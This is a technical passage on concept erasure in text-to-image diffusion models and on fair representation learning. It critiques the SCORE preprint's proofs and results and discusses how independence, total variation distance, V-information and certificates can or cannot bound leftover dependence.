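The table combines SCORE's main results on Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open image generator, with tests that leave out one part of the method. "Concept detected" is the share of images generated from prompts for the concept in which a separate classifier still finds it. FID compares the statistics of two collections of images, and lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt, and higher is better. The other methods also modify the generator or its training. For example, ESD fine-tunes the generator to steer away from the concept, and UCE edits the generator's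 weights with a formula.

| Method | Concept detected | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 15.2% | 19.3 | 29.8 |
| UCE | 6.1% | 21.0 | 28.5 |
| MACE | 2.4% | 15.7 | 31.4 |
| EraseAnything | 1.8% | 16.0 | 30.2 |
| ANT | 1.2% | 14.6 | 31.0 |
| SCORE | 0.4% | 14.3 | 32.0 |
| SCORE without the discriminator | 8.1% | 14.0 | 32.1 |
| SCORE without the penalty | 0.6% | 20.4 | 27.5 |
| SCORE without the 5% restriction | 0.5% | 16.8 | 30.2 |

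On these figures, most of the erasure comes from the discriminator, and the penalty preserves image quality. With 50 concepts erased at once, the detection rate was 1.5% for SCORE, 3.9% for ANT and 5.2% for MACE. Prompts designed to bring back an erased concept succeeded 2.3% of the time against SCORE, compared with 18.5% for ANT and 25.7% for MACE.

These results come from the developers' own preprint, which gives no confidence intervals and is inconsistent in places. The main text describes 8,000 training steps on eight GPUs, while the appendix describes 1,000 steps on one. The appendix also attributes some of its results to FADE. The paper's combined score for erasure and image quality is 90.7 for SCORE and 66.2 for the variant without the discriminator. But that variant has a better FID and CLIP score than full SCORE, so its combined score should be at least 87 by the appendix's formula.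 The abstract mentions results on a second generator, FLUX, but the results tables contain none.

The paper doesn't measure total variation distance or mutual information in its main text or appendix. It also doesn't report the discriminator's final accuracy, which would at least be related to the distance. In FADE, Fu and colleagues say the discriminator's accuracy fell to nearly 50%, and argue that an accuracy of at most 55% limits the distance to 0.1. That limit holds only for the best possible discriminator. If a trained discriminator is right 55% of the time on equally common sets, the distance is at least 0.1, because a better discriminator might be more accurate.

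### Independence and absence

Even a distance of zero would not show that the generator had stopped drawing dogs. $C$ describes the prompt, not the picture, so independence means only that the picture doesn't reveal whether the prompt mentioned a dog. Four imaginary generators illustrate the difference:

| Generator | Dogs shown, dog prompts | Dogs shown, neutral prompts | Total variation distance |
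|---|---|---|---|
| Draws from the same set of dog pictures for every prompt | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Reads "dog" as "object", and 5% of its "object" pictures show a dog | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Gives a blank image for dog prompts and ordinary dog-free images otherwise | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Never draws dogs, but its dog prompts describe parks and its neutral prompts describe offices | 0% | 0% | close to 1 |

The first generator is perfectly independent but useless for erasure. The last one no longer draws dogs at all, but it is far from independent because parks and offices look different. Training it towards independence would require it to stop drawing what the prompts describe.

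ε-independence does limit how often the concept appears, as noted earlier:

$$P(\text{dog shown}\mid C{=}1)\le P(\text{dog shown}\mid C{=}0)+\varepsilon.$$

The baseline, the rate for neutral prompts, matters as much as $\varepsilon$. Suppose the neutral prompts ask for "a pet" and 40% of the pictures show dogs. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, prompts that ask for a dog could still produce one 41% of the time. The FADE paper (Fu et al.) observes that independence makes the two rates equal, and it takes the baseline to be essentially zero if the neutral prompts are unrelated to the concept.

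They also recommend neutral prompts that match the concept prompts except for the concept itself, for example by replacing "airplane" with "object". These two recommendations conflict. Unrelated prompts rarely produce the concept, but they differ from the concept prompts in many other ways, such as describing an office instead of a park. Matched prompts isolate the concept, but their context may suggest it. For example, "an object on a lead, chasing a ball" could easily produce a dog.

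Paraphrases can also raise the baseline. If $C$ records only whether the word "dog" appears, then "a four-legged pet that barks" counts as a neutral prompt. A generator that draws dogs for such prompts could also draw them for prompts containing the word and still have output independent of $C$. Labelling the paraphrase as a concept prompt avoids this problem, but someone has to think of every paraphrase.

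A stricter definition compares prompts one at a time. *TRACE* (Carter, 2025) requires the edited generator's images for each concept prompt to have the same distribution as the original generator's images for the matched neutral prompt. The edited generator should also respond to unrelated prompts almost as the original does. Comparing with the original rules out the generator that draws a dog for every prompt, unless the original already did so.

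Carter states a theorem that shows how to achieve this exactly by editing the layers through which the words of a prompt influence the picture. After the edit, the vector for "dog" has the same effect in those layers as the vector for "object". However, a text encoder computes each word's vector partly from the surrounding words, so the vectors for other words in the prompt can also carry information about dogs. Carter mentions this problem, but the proof covers only the vector for the concept word.

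The absence of a concept can mean more than a low rate of appearance in images from ordinary prompts. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes between methods that steer the generator away from a concept and methods that suppress the generator's ability to produce it. The paper's ideal is a generator that does not produce the concept under any circumstances and retains no knowledge of it. Independence between prompts and images cannot establish this, because it describes only the images from a particular set of prompts.

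### Does independence carry over to other prompts?

Fu and colleagues claim that if $C$ and the image are independent, they remain independent for any adversarial choice of prompts. In their proof, they state that the adversarial images come from the same distributions given $C$ as the original images. But each of those distributions is an average over one set of prompts, and choosing different prompts changes the average.

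For example, suppose neutral prompts produce a dog 1% of the time. Of 100 equally common dog prompts, one always produces a dog and the other 99 never do. Dogs then appear in 1% of the images from each set of prompts. If the images are otherwise alike, $C$ and $Z$ are exactly independent. An attacker who finds the one working prompt and uses only that prompt gets a dog every time, and the total variation distance between the attacker's images and the neutral ones is 0.99, up from 0 for the full set of dog prompts.

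Matching every pair of prompts fixes part of this problem. If each concept prompt produces the same distribution as its neutral partner, an attacker can choose some pairs more often than others without creating any dependence. But the guarantee doesn't cover prompts outside those pairs, including new paraphrases.

Fu and colleagues report that SCORE blocked some paraphrases, including "a four-legged pet that barks". This is better evidence of robustness than the lemma, but only for the kinds of prompts they tried. They also concede that unusual paraphrases and combined prompts may still bring back traces of a concept, which would be impossible if the lemma were true and training had achieved independence. Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, found that generators still showed the concept at measurable rates after erasure. For one method, the rate was 14.1% on one set of prompts and 85.5%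 on another.

### Does erasing each concept erase them together?

An image can be independent of each concept separately without being independent of all of them together, contrary to what SCORE claims. Let $C_1$ record whether the prompt mentions a dog and $C_2$ whether it mentions Van Gogh, with all four combinations equally common. Suppose the generator makes a colour image when the prompt mentions exactly one of them and a black-and-white image otherwise. Half of the images are in colour whether or not the prompt mentions a dog, and the same is true for Van Gogh. Colour is therefore independent of each concept, but it reveals one bit about the combination, as in the earlier exclusive-or example.

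Fu and colleagues rely on the inequality $I(C_1,C_2;Z)\le I(C_1;Z)+I(C_2;Z)$, which they justify by saying that mutual information is sub-additive. For independent concepts, the inequality points the other way:

$$I(C_1,C_2;Z)=I(C_1;Z)+I(C_2;Z\mid C_1)\ge I(C_1;Z)+I(C_2;Z).$$

The equality is the chain rule for mutual information. The inequality holds because independent concepts satisfy $I(C_2;Z\mid C_1)=I(C_2;C_1,Z)$, and $C_1$ and $Z$ together provide at least as much information about $C_2$ as $Z$ alone. The paper also has a related theorem that erasing "dog" ensures independence from "dog" within prompts that mention Van Gogh, but its proof assumes this conclusion, and the colour example is a counterexample.

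A developer could make the guarantee valid by treating the four combinations of $C_1$ and $C_2$ as one concept with four values. Another way is to erase $C_1$ and then make the image independent of $C_2$ separately among prompts with $C_1$ and among prompts without it.

If no dog prompt in a collection ever produces a dog, then no prompt in the collection that mentions both a dog and Van Gogh does either. A low but positive rate across all dog prompts doesn't guarantee a low rate for that combination. Suppose 0.4% of images from dog prompts show a dog, and 1% of those prompts also mention Van Gogh. If all the dogs come from the prompts that mention both, those prompts produce a dog 40% of the time.

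### Does training reach independence?

Fu and colleagues argue that training reaches an equilibrium at which the two distributions are identical. Part of the argument is correct. If the two sets of prompts are equally common, the best possible discriminator's average log score is

$$\mathrm{JS}(P_1,P_0)-1\ \text{bits}.$$

A generator that minimises this score therefore minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when $P_1=P_0$.

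But training may not reach that minimum. If the sets of images produced by dog prompts and neutral prompts don't overlap, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 1 bit, however small the visible differences are. It stays at 1 bit after any small change to the generator that doesn't create overlap, so the loss has no slope for gradient descent to follow. An imperfect discriminator may still give a useful slope, but the convergence theorem assumes a perfect one.

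SCORE also changes only 5% of the generator's weights, and perhaps no setting of those weights makes the distributions equal. Many weights affect both dog prompts and neutral prompts, so the penalty for changing neutral images can stop training before it reaches independence. If the discriminator's accuracy falls to 50%, the discriminator might be too weak to find the remaining differences.

*A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* (Novello, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) proves a more limited result for a similar contest between a generator and a discriminator. Under several assumptions, training converges to an equilibrium if it starts close enough to it and takes small enough steps. The result does not guarantee that training from an ordinary generator will get that close.

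### Moving the concept towards an anchor

Novello and colleagues also study losses that need no discriminator. They choose an *anchor*, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh", and train the edited generator to respond to the concept as the original generator responds to the anchor. At each step, both generators give a bell-curve distribution for the next, slightly less noisy image. The two distributions have the same spread, so comparing them depends only on the squared difference $m$ between the generators' outputs.

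Many earlier methods minimise $m$ directly, which corresponds to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Novello and colleagues replace it with other f-divergences, the family of measures that average a convex function of the density ratio. Apart from constants and weights that depend on the step, three of the losses are:

| Divergence | Loss | Slope relative to $m$ | Slope at $m=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger | $1-e^{-m}$ | $e^{-m}$ | 0.14 |
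| Kullback–Leibler | $m$ | 1 | 1 |
| Pearson $\chi^2$ | $e^{m}-1$ | $e^{m}$ | 7.4 |

All three losses are smallest at $m=0$, so they have the same ideal solution, but they differ in how strongly a large mismatch affects training. When the mismatch is large, the Hellinger loss leads to small changes, whereas the $\chi^2$ loss leads to drastic ones.

When the centres of these curves are $\Delta$ standard deviations apart, the total variation distance is $2\Phi(\Delta/2)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. Novello and colleagues say that the distance has no closed form, which is true only if $\Phi$ is not allowed in the formula.

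Matching individual steps could also give a guarantee for finished images. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two whole sequences of steps is the sum of the average divergences at each step. If that sum is $\kappa$ nats, Pinsker's inequality and the data-processing inequality give

$$P_{\text{edited}}(\text{shown}\mid\text{concept})\le P_{\text{original}}(\text{shown}\mid\text{anchor})+\sqrt{\kappa/2}.$$

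A total of 0.02 nats would therefore allow the concept to appear at most 10 percentage points more often than it does for the anchor. The average must be taken over images that the original generator produces for the anchor, with the correct weight for each step, so a low training loss on other images would not be enough. For ε-independence between the concept and the anchor in the *edited* generator, a developer would also need to limit how much the anchor's images have changed.

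The anchor plays the same role as a neutral prompt, so its baseline matters here too. Novello and colleagues note that researchers disagree about which anchors are best. A close anchor keeps the image relevant to the prompt, but the concept seems to return more easily if someone later fine-tunes the generator. A distant anchor makes the concept less likely to return but produces images unrelated to the prompt.

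The experiments erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and used CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to check whether generated images still matched the style. "Other concepts recognised" measures how well the generator preserved the concepts it was meant to keep.

| Training loss | Van Gogh recognised | Other concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Squared difference, an earlier method | 0.2 | 0.78 |
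| Hellinger, no discriminator | 0.2 | 0.78 |
| $\chi^2$, no discriminator | 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Hellinger, with a discriminator | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Jensen–Shannon, with a discriminator | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Kullback–Leibler, with a discriminator | 1.0 | 0.82 |

The Jensen–Shannon version resembles SCORE's adversarial training, but it left the style recognisable in most images. The generators and training procedures differ, so this doesn't refute SCORE's reported results, but it is evidence against assuming that such training reaches independence. Novello and colleagues attribute the remaining style to small training batches, from which a discriminator can estimate the divergence only roughly.

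The Hellinger loss usually protects other concepts better than the squared difference does, but it doesn't always erase more, although they also claim that it consistently outperforms the squared difference. When they trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to erase Grumpy Cat, a famous internet cat, CLIP still recognised it in 70% of images with the Hellinger loss and 53% with the squared difference. CLIP recognised Snoopy, which they wanted to keep, in 97% of images with the Hellinger loss and 70% with the squared difference.

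The Hellinger loss reduced the nudity detection rate on a standard set of prompts from 66.9% to 6.3%, compared with 12.0% for the earlier squared-difference method. On prompts from an attack called Ring-A-Bell, the earlier method did better, with a rate of 6.3% against 15.7% for the Hellinger loss.

### Certifying how often the concept reappears

A developer who wants the concept to be absent can try to bound the reappearance rate directly. The number of successful attacks depends on how long the attacker searches, so counting them isn't enough. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Mansi, Marzari and Leofante, 2026) tested three methods for erasing sexual content from SD-Turbo, a fast image generator. With 100 attack queries, no attack succeeded against any of the methods. With 10,000 queries, the success rate was 8% for ESD, 65% for UCE and 60% for TraSCE.

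Their certificate instead bounds the probability that the concept appears when the generator receives a randomly altered concept prompt. The procedure works on the vectors that encode prompts:

1. Find a direction that separates vectors for concept prompts from vectors for ordinary prompts.
2. Move each concept prompt's vector a random distance along that direction.
3. Use a classifier to check that the new vector still represents the concept.
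4. Generate images from the vectors that pass, and use another classifier to look for the concept in them.

If a vector fails the check in step 3, the certificate counts it as a possible reappearance. The bound adds the failure rate from step 3, the detection rate from step 4, the error rates of both classifiers, and margins for chance variation. The margins come from Hoeffding's inequality, which says how many independent trials are needed to estimate a rate to a given accuracy. For a margin of 0.005 with a 0.1% chance of error, the number is

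$$\frac{\ln(1/0.001)}{2\times0.005^2}\approx138{,}156.$$

As an example, Mansi and colleagues calculate the bound for violent content from SDXL-Turbo before any erasure:

| Part of the bound | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Altered prompts that failed the check | 0.268 |
| Images in which the classifier found violence | 0.158 |
| Error rate of the prompt classifier | 0.134 |
| Error rate of the image classifier | 0.137 |
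| Margins for chance variation | 0.040 |
| Total | 0.737 |

With 99% confidence, the reappearance rate is at most 73.7%. Most of this bound does not come from violent images, since the same calculation would have given 57.9% even if the image classifier had found no violence.

After erasure, the average bounds ranged from 0.051 to 0.711 across six methods, two generators and three kinds of concept. The lowest, for artistic styles on SD-Turbo, is surprising because the margins alone contribute 0.040, which leaves only 0.011 for everything else, including classifier errors. That makes sense only if the two classifiers were almost perfect for those styles, but in a separate comparison their error rates on SD-Turbo were 5.8% and 6.9%.

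In 4 of the 36 cases, at least one attack succeeded more often than the certified bound. For artistic styles erased from SD-Turbo with MACE, for example, the bound was 42.7% but one attack succeeded 50.2% of the time. Mansi and colleagues suggest that the attacks found nonsensical prompts outside the region the team had searched. These results are consistent with the theorem, which bounds the average rate over random changes along one direction, because an attacker can choose prompts that work unusually well. But they contradict the claim that the certificate covers the whole neighbourhood of a concept uniformly. As with SCORE, the average can be low even if one prompt always works.

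The number of trials also overstates how many different prompts the researchers tested, because they created the 138,156 altered prompts from only 600 originals, about 230 from each. Hoeffding's inequality still applies if the random changes are independent, but the result then describes those 600 prompts and their variations. If the originals are a random sample of a larger population of prompts, a guarantee for that population must treat them as 600 independent observations, and the margin would grow from 0.005 to about 0.076.

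## How can the remaining dependence be measured or certified?

The certificate for image generators bounds the probability of one event, the concept appearing in a picture. ε-independence concerns every event, including ones nobody has thought to test. A developer can show that the total variation distance is large by finding one event whose probability differs a lot between the groups, but showing that it is small requires ruling out all such events.

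### What a probe's accuracy shows

The outputs for which a probe guesses $C=1$ form an event. If the probe's balanced accuracy is $a$, the probability of this event differs by $2a-1$ between the groups, so

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0)\ge 2a-1.$$

A balanced accuracy of 70% therefore proves that the distance is at least 0.4. If a probe's balanced accuracy is only 50%, it gives the trivial lower bound of zero, and another probe might still do better.

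Chance variation weakens the evidence further. Suppose a probe is right about 51% of 2,000 new test items, half from each group. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/2000}\approx0.011$, so the 95% margin is about 2.2 percentage points. The true accuracy could be anywhere from 48.8% to 53.2%, which corresponds to a distance between zero and 0.064. Even the upper figure applies only to this probe, and another might do better. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 9,600 test items, and detecting an accuracy of 50.5%, the most that $\varepsilon=0.01$ allows, would take about 38,400.

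Trying more probes makes the search more thorough, but the best score is then partly luck. If 20 useless probes guessed independently on 2,000 items, the best would score about 52.1% on average. A developer should choose the best probe on one test set and report its accuracy on another.

### Information that a family of classifiers can use

Many probes output a probability for each value of $C$. The average logarithmic penalty of such a probe can't be lower than $H(C\mid Z)$, so subtracting the penalty from $H(C)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) turns this into a measure called predictive V-information. Let $\mathcal V$ be a family of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and let $f[z](c)$ be the probability that classifier $f$ gives to $c$ after seeing $z$. The best classifier in the family has an average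 penalty of

$$H_{\mathcal V}(C\mid Z)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac{1}{f[Z](C)}\right].$$

Write $H_{\mathcal V}(C)$ for the lowest penalty without access to $Z$. The V-information is the improvement that $Z$ makes possible:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to C)=H_{\mathcal V}(C)-H_{\mathcal V}(C\mid Z).$$

If the family includes every constant prediction, V-information lies between zero and $I(C;Z)$. With no restriction on the family, it equals $I(C;Z)$.

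Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase when someone processes $Z$. In an earlier example, $Z$ was $-1$ or $1$ for women and $-2$ or $2$ for men. Linear classifiers can't extract any information about gender from $Z$, but they can extract a full bit from $Z^2$. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. A developer who shows that linear V-information is zero therefore hasn't limited what a customer can learn by squaring a few coordinates.

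*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes pointwise V-information, which measures how much $Z$ improves the prediction for a single person and can be negative if $Z$ misleads the classifier. For the rare giveaway described earlier, the average V-information is tiny, but the exposed woman's pointwise value is one bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes conditional V-information, which measures what $Z$ adds for an observer who already knows another variable $W$.

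### What linear guardedness guarantees

Belrose and colleagues proved that linear guardedness is equivalent to equal group means. One direction uses Jensen's inequality. Let the linear predictor be $b+w\cdot Z$, and let $L$ be a loss that is convex in the prediction. If both groups have mean $\mu$, then

$$\mathbb E\big[L(b+w\cdot Z,\,c)\mid C=c\big]\ \ge\ L(b+w\cdot\mu,\,c).$$

The right side is the loss of a constant prediction, so no linear predictor can do better than the best constant.

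For the other direction, consider a logistic classifier, which gives $C=1$ the probability $\sigma(b+w\cdot Z)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If ignoring $Z$ is optimal, the slope of the average penalty must be zero at $w=0$:

$$\mathbb E[\sigma(b)-C]=0,\qquad \mathbb E\big[(\sigma(b)-C)\,Z\big]=0.$$

The left equation gives $\sigma(b)=\pi$. The right one then becomes $\pi(1-\pi)(\mu_1-\mu_0)=0$, so the means are equal.

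Equal means are much easier to check than equal distributions. For a vector with 768 coordinates, a developer has to compare only 768 pairs of averages. But distributions with equal means may not overlap at all. Let $Z$ be $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability when $C=0$, and always 0 when $C=1$. Both means are zero, so $Z$ is linearly guarded, but the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1.

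Even a linear score with a cutoff can detect the concept here. If the groups are equally common, guessing $C=0$ when $Z>\tfrac12$ and $C=1$ otherwise is right 75% of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover this rule because the number of errors is not a convex function of the score. A logistic classifier with score $Z-\tfrac12$ in favour of $C=0$ makes the same guesses, but its average penalty is 1.13 bits, worse than the 1 bit for ignoring $Z$. The penalty for being confidently wrong whenever $Z=-1$ outweighs the gain from the other cases.

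Such a rule can be arbitrarily close to 100% accurate even when the means are equal. For example, if $Z$ is 1 with probability 0.99 and $-99$ with probability 0.01 when $C=0$, and still 0 when $C=1$, both means remain zero and the same cutoff is right 99.5% of the time.

The same caution applies to fairness. Belrose and colleagues show that linear guardedness is equivalent to "statistical parity" for linear predictors, where parity means that the average score is the same in every group. In the example with $Z=\pm1$, the two groups have the same average score, but an employer who accepts everyone with $Z>\tfrac12$ accepts half of one group and nobody from the other. Belrose and colleagues also note that the probabilities from a multiclass logistic classifier can leak the erased concept to a second classifier that takes them as input, because the two classifiers combined are no longer linear.

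### Information that no practical probe can find

A nonlinear probe can still miss information in $Z$. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* gives the example of encrypted military messages, which have high mutual information with the plans they conceal. Suppose $Z$ contains a copy of $C$ under public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt but only the holder of the private key can decrypt efficiently. Each encryption uses fresh random data, so two encryptions of the same value look different.

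An observer with unlimited time could encrypt 0 and 1 using every possible random input and see which one produces the observed text. The total variation distance is therefore 1, and $I(C;Z)=H(C)$. But if the encryption is secure, no probe that runs in a realistic time can predict $C$ noticeably better than chance. Someone who obtained the private key could quickly decrypt the text.

Belrose and colleagues suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it. If the representation contained an encrypted copy of $C$, an eraser might be unable to find and remove it without destroying much else.

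### Why a trained discriminator cannot supply an upper bound

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, consider a data owner who sells representations to companies that may discriminate. They train an encoder against an adversary $h$ that tries to identify the group, with the objective

$$P_0(h=0)+P_1(h=1)-1.$$

The remaining dependence can be measured as $2a-1$, where $a$ is the balanced accuracy of an adversary that predicts the concept from the representation. For the best possible adversary, this equals the total variation distance between the representation's distributions in the two groups, so it is an upper bound on the demographic parity gap of any classifier that takes only the representation as input.

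The data owner, however, has only a trained network. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that if this network is weak, the owner will underestimate how unfair a customer's classifier can be.

In *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020) measured how large the error can be. They trained encoders on two artificial datasets, one with a three-dimensional spiral for each group and one with simple drawings in which shape was the concept to hide. After training, they compared the dependence that the method's own auditor measured with the gap that a fresh classifier achieved. The fresh classifier included the decoder, a network that had learned to reconstruct the original data from the representation without using $C$. Each figure is a median over 100 runs.

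| Training method | Spirals, own auditor | Spirals, fresh classifier | Drawings, own auditor | Drawings, fresh classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary with cross-entropy loss | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Adversary with error averaged by group | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Noise added to the representation | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The fresh classifier identified the group with a balanced accuracy of about 90%, even though both adversarial methods had appeared to remove almost all of the concept from the spirals.

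Other measures of distance can miss dependence too. Madras and colleagues tested representations of health-insurance records, where $C$ was whether a patient was over or under 70. They used maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of smooth functions in the two groups. The discrepancy was 0.000027 for their own representation and 0.000034 for one from another adversarial method. A newly trained network predicted the age group correctly for 76.1% of patients from their representation and 78.7% from the other, while always guessing the larger group would have been right about 74% of the time. A representation trained without any fairness constraint had a much larger discrepancy, 0.011, but the network predicted age group from it no more accurately than from the other adversarial method's representation.

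#### SCORE's sample-size theorem

Fu and colleagues claim that enough training images guarantee ε-independence. Their theorem gives the number as

$$n=O\!\left(\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible the discriminators are: it is the largest number of points that they can divide into two groups in every possible way.

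The theory behind this formula shows that, with enough images, every discriminator in the chosen class has about the same accuracy on the sample as on new images. It therefore controls

$$\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}|P_1(h=1)-P_0(h=1)|,$$

the largest difference that the class $\mathcal H$ can see. The total variation distance takes the largest difference over all events. With an encrypted copy of $C$ in the image, every practical discriminator could stay close to chance while the distance was 1. The sample size also can't make the generator independent, because a larger sample from an unedited generator would only measure its leakage more precisely.

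A more flexible class of discriminators can detect more of the remaining dependence but needs more data. If the class had a VC dimension of one million and $\varepsilon$ were 0.01, the formula would give ten billion images, times an unknown constant.

Fu and colleagues state two other results that use a discriminator to bound mutual information from above. The first is a bound of $1-\mathbb E[h(D^*(Z))]$ bits, where $h$ is binary entropy and $D^*$ is the best possible discriminator. This holds with equality when the groups are equally common. It fails for a trained discriminator, because a discriminator that always outputs one half would give a bound of zero however much information leaked. The second is that the adversarial loss, maximised over discriminators, is an upper bound on $I(C;Z)$. A discriminator that always outputs one half gives a loss of 2 bits, so the maximum is at least 2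 bits. This bound is true but useless, because a binary concept can leak at most 1 bit.

#### Why no test can solve the problem in general

The difficulty would remain even with a better discriminator. Suppose $Z$ has 40 yes/no coordinates, giving about 1.1 trillion equally likely values, and a coin toss permanently assigns each value to one of the two groups. $Z$ then determines $C$, so the total variation distance is 1 and the mutual information is almost exactly 1 bit.

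An auditor sees the values and groups of 10,000 people. The chance that at least two of them share a value is only about one in 22,000. If none do, the auditor sees 10,000 different values with groups that look like coin tosses, exactly as if $Z$ and $C$ were independent. So any method that reliably gives a small upper bound on the distance, or on the mutual information, when $Z$ and $C$ are independent will also do so when $Z$ reveals $C$ completely.

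Gitiaux and Rangwala prove that, for a deterministic encoder with $K$ possible outputs and any auditor who sees $n$ people, there is a distribution for which the auditor's estimate of the distance is off by at least about $(1-1/K)^n$ on average. With 10,000 people, this lower bound is almost 1 for a trillion outputs and practically zero for a hundred. For a one-to-one encoder of continuous data, no sample is large enough to guarantee an accurate estimate.

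Real data are unlikely to follow such a contrived pattern, but a certificate must still exclude it. Researchers have done this by limiting the number of outputs, using known densities or adding noise.

### Encoders with finitely many outputs

Suppose an eraser has $k$ possible outputs, or cells, and the developer has data from $n$ people in each group who played no part in training it. Let $\hat P_c$ be the observed frequencies of the cells in group $c$. The frequency of a cell with probability $p_i$ typically errs by at most $\sqrt{p_i/n}$, so

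$$\mathbb E\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat P_c,P_c)\le\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^k\sqrt{\frac{p_i}{n}}\le\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

The last step holds because the sum of the square roots is largest when all cells are equally likely. With 100 cells and 10,000 people in each group, the expected error is at most 0.05 for each group. The measured distance between the groups is therefore within 0.10 of the true distance on average.

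Total variation distance estimated from samples tends to be too high, because chance differences make the two groups look less alike than they are. If both groups had the same distribution over 100 equally likely cells, the true distance and mutual information would be zero. With 10,000 samples from each group, however, the estimated distance would average about 0.056 and the estimated mutual information about 0.0036 bits.

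This bias is useful for an upper bound. Total variation distance is convex, so the average measured distance is never below the true one. Replacing one person in the data changes the measured distance by at most $1/n$. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to functions of many independent observations, then gives with confidence $1-\delta$

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0)\le\mathrm{TV}(\hat P_1,\hat P_0)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

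For 95% confidence and 10,000 people per group, the margin is 0.017. A perfect eraser with 100 equally likely cells would receive a certificate of about 0.073. Lowering that to 0.01 would take about 540,000 people per group. In the example with a trillion values, the inequality still holds, but the measured distance is 1 because the samples share no values.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023), in *FARE*, used a decision tree as the encoder. The tree sorts people by a series of questions about their data, and everyone who reaches the same leaf gets the same representation. Their certificate starts from the balanced accuracy of the best possible adversary:

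$$\sum_z P(z)\max\left\{\frac{P(C{=}1\mid z)}{2\pi},\ \frac{P(C{=}0\mid z)}{2(1-\pi)}\right\}.$$

They bound each part separately:

1. The training data give a confidence interval for how common each group is.
2. A separate validation set gives an interval for each group's share of every cell. The procedure divides the allowed probability of error among the cells, so all the intervals hold together.
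3. A test set gives an estimate of the average over cells, and Hoeffding's inequality provides the margin.

Doubling the result and subtracting 1 gives an upper bound on the demographic parity gap of every classifier. The bound holds with 95% confidence and needs no assumptions about the distribution of the data or the kind of classifier. But if a developer tried 50 trees and released the one with the lowest certificate, each certificate would have to hold with 99.9% confidence for the chosen one to hold with 95%.

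On health-insurance records with age as the concept, one classifier had a gap of 26.2 percentage points, and the certified upper bound was 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below the bound. The bound covers the worst possible classifier, so comparing it with the gap of one customer's classifier doesn't show how loose the bound is.

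The distinction matters more when customers use the representation for new tasks. Jovanović and colleagues predicted five medical conditions that the encoder had not been trained to predict. When they allowed a measured gap of up to 0.20, the certificates were between 0.48 and 0.73. When they allowed only 0.05, the certificates fell to 0.12 for three conditions but were still 0.43 and 0.57 for the other two. A classifier can therefore have a small gap even when the certificate for its representation allows a much larger one.

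*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) lets the user choose the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level before training. It claims that the guarantee covers every later classifier, including adversarial ones. The paper notes that a developer can use upper bounds from earlier work instead of relying on an optimal adversary. This matters for a continuous representation because a finite sample can't confirm that an adversary is optimal.

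### Encoders with known densities

If a developer knows the probability density of the original data in each group, a suitable encoder makes the output densities known too. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) uses a separate invertible map $f_c$ for each group. The density of the output then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

$$p_c(z)=p_{X\mid c}\big(f_c^{-1}(z)\big)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f_c^{-1}(z)}{\partial z}\right|.$$

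Applying the same invertible map to everyone would not hide the group, because an observer could undo it. This encoder needs each person's group label to choose between its two maps, so it is not an erasure function in the sense used here.

With both densities, the developer can calculate the total variation distance by drawing outputs from group 1 and averaging

$$\max\left\{0,\ 1-\frac{p_0(z)}{p_1(z)}\right\}.$$

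Each term lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.012 for 10,000 draws at 95% confidence, however many coordinates $Z$ has. *Fair Normalizing Flows* points out that adversarial training can't give an upper bound on the distance because it minimises only a lower bound.

The weak point is that a developer usually has to estimate the density of the original data. Suppose the estimates match the earlier example of two bell curves, centred on 1 for women and −1 for men. Shifting both to 0 then appears to give a distance of zero, but if women's values are really centred on 1.1, the true distance is 0.04.

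The developer must add the total variation error of each group's estimated density to the certificate. For continuous data, no finite sample can bound those errors without assumptions about the densities. Jovanović and colleagues make this objection and note that the usual assumptions limit how quickly the density can change.

### Added noise

Gitiaux and Rangwala smooth the representation itself by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each coordinate. The noise blurs any pattern that depends on the exact value of $Z$, such as one set by a separate coin toss for each value.

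Their auditor places a bell curve around each sampled vector, adds up the curves within each group, and guesses the group with the higher total. Let $R$ be the greatest length a vector can have before the noise. On average, the auditor's result falls short of the true distance by at most

$$2e^{R^2/(2\sigma^2)}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_0}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}\right),$$

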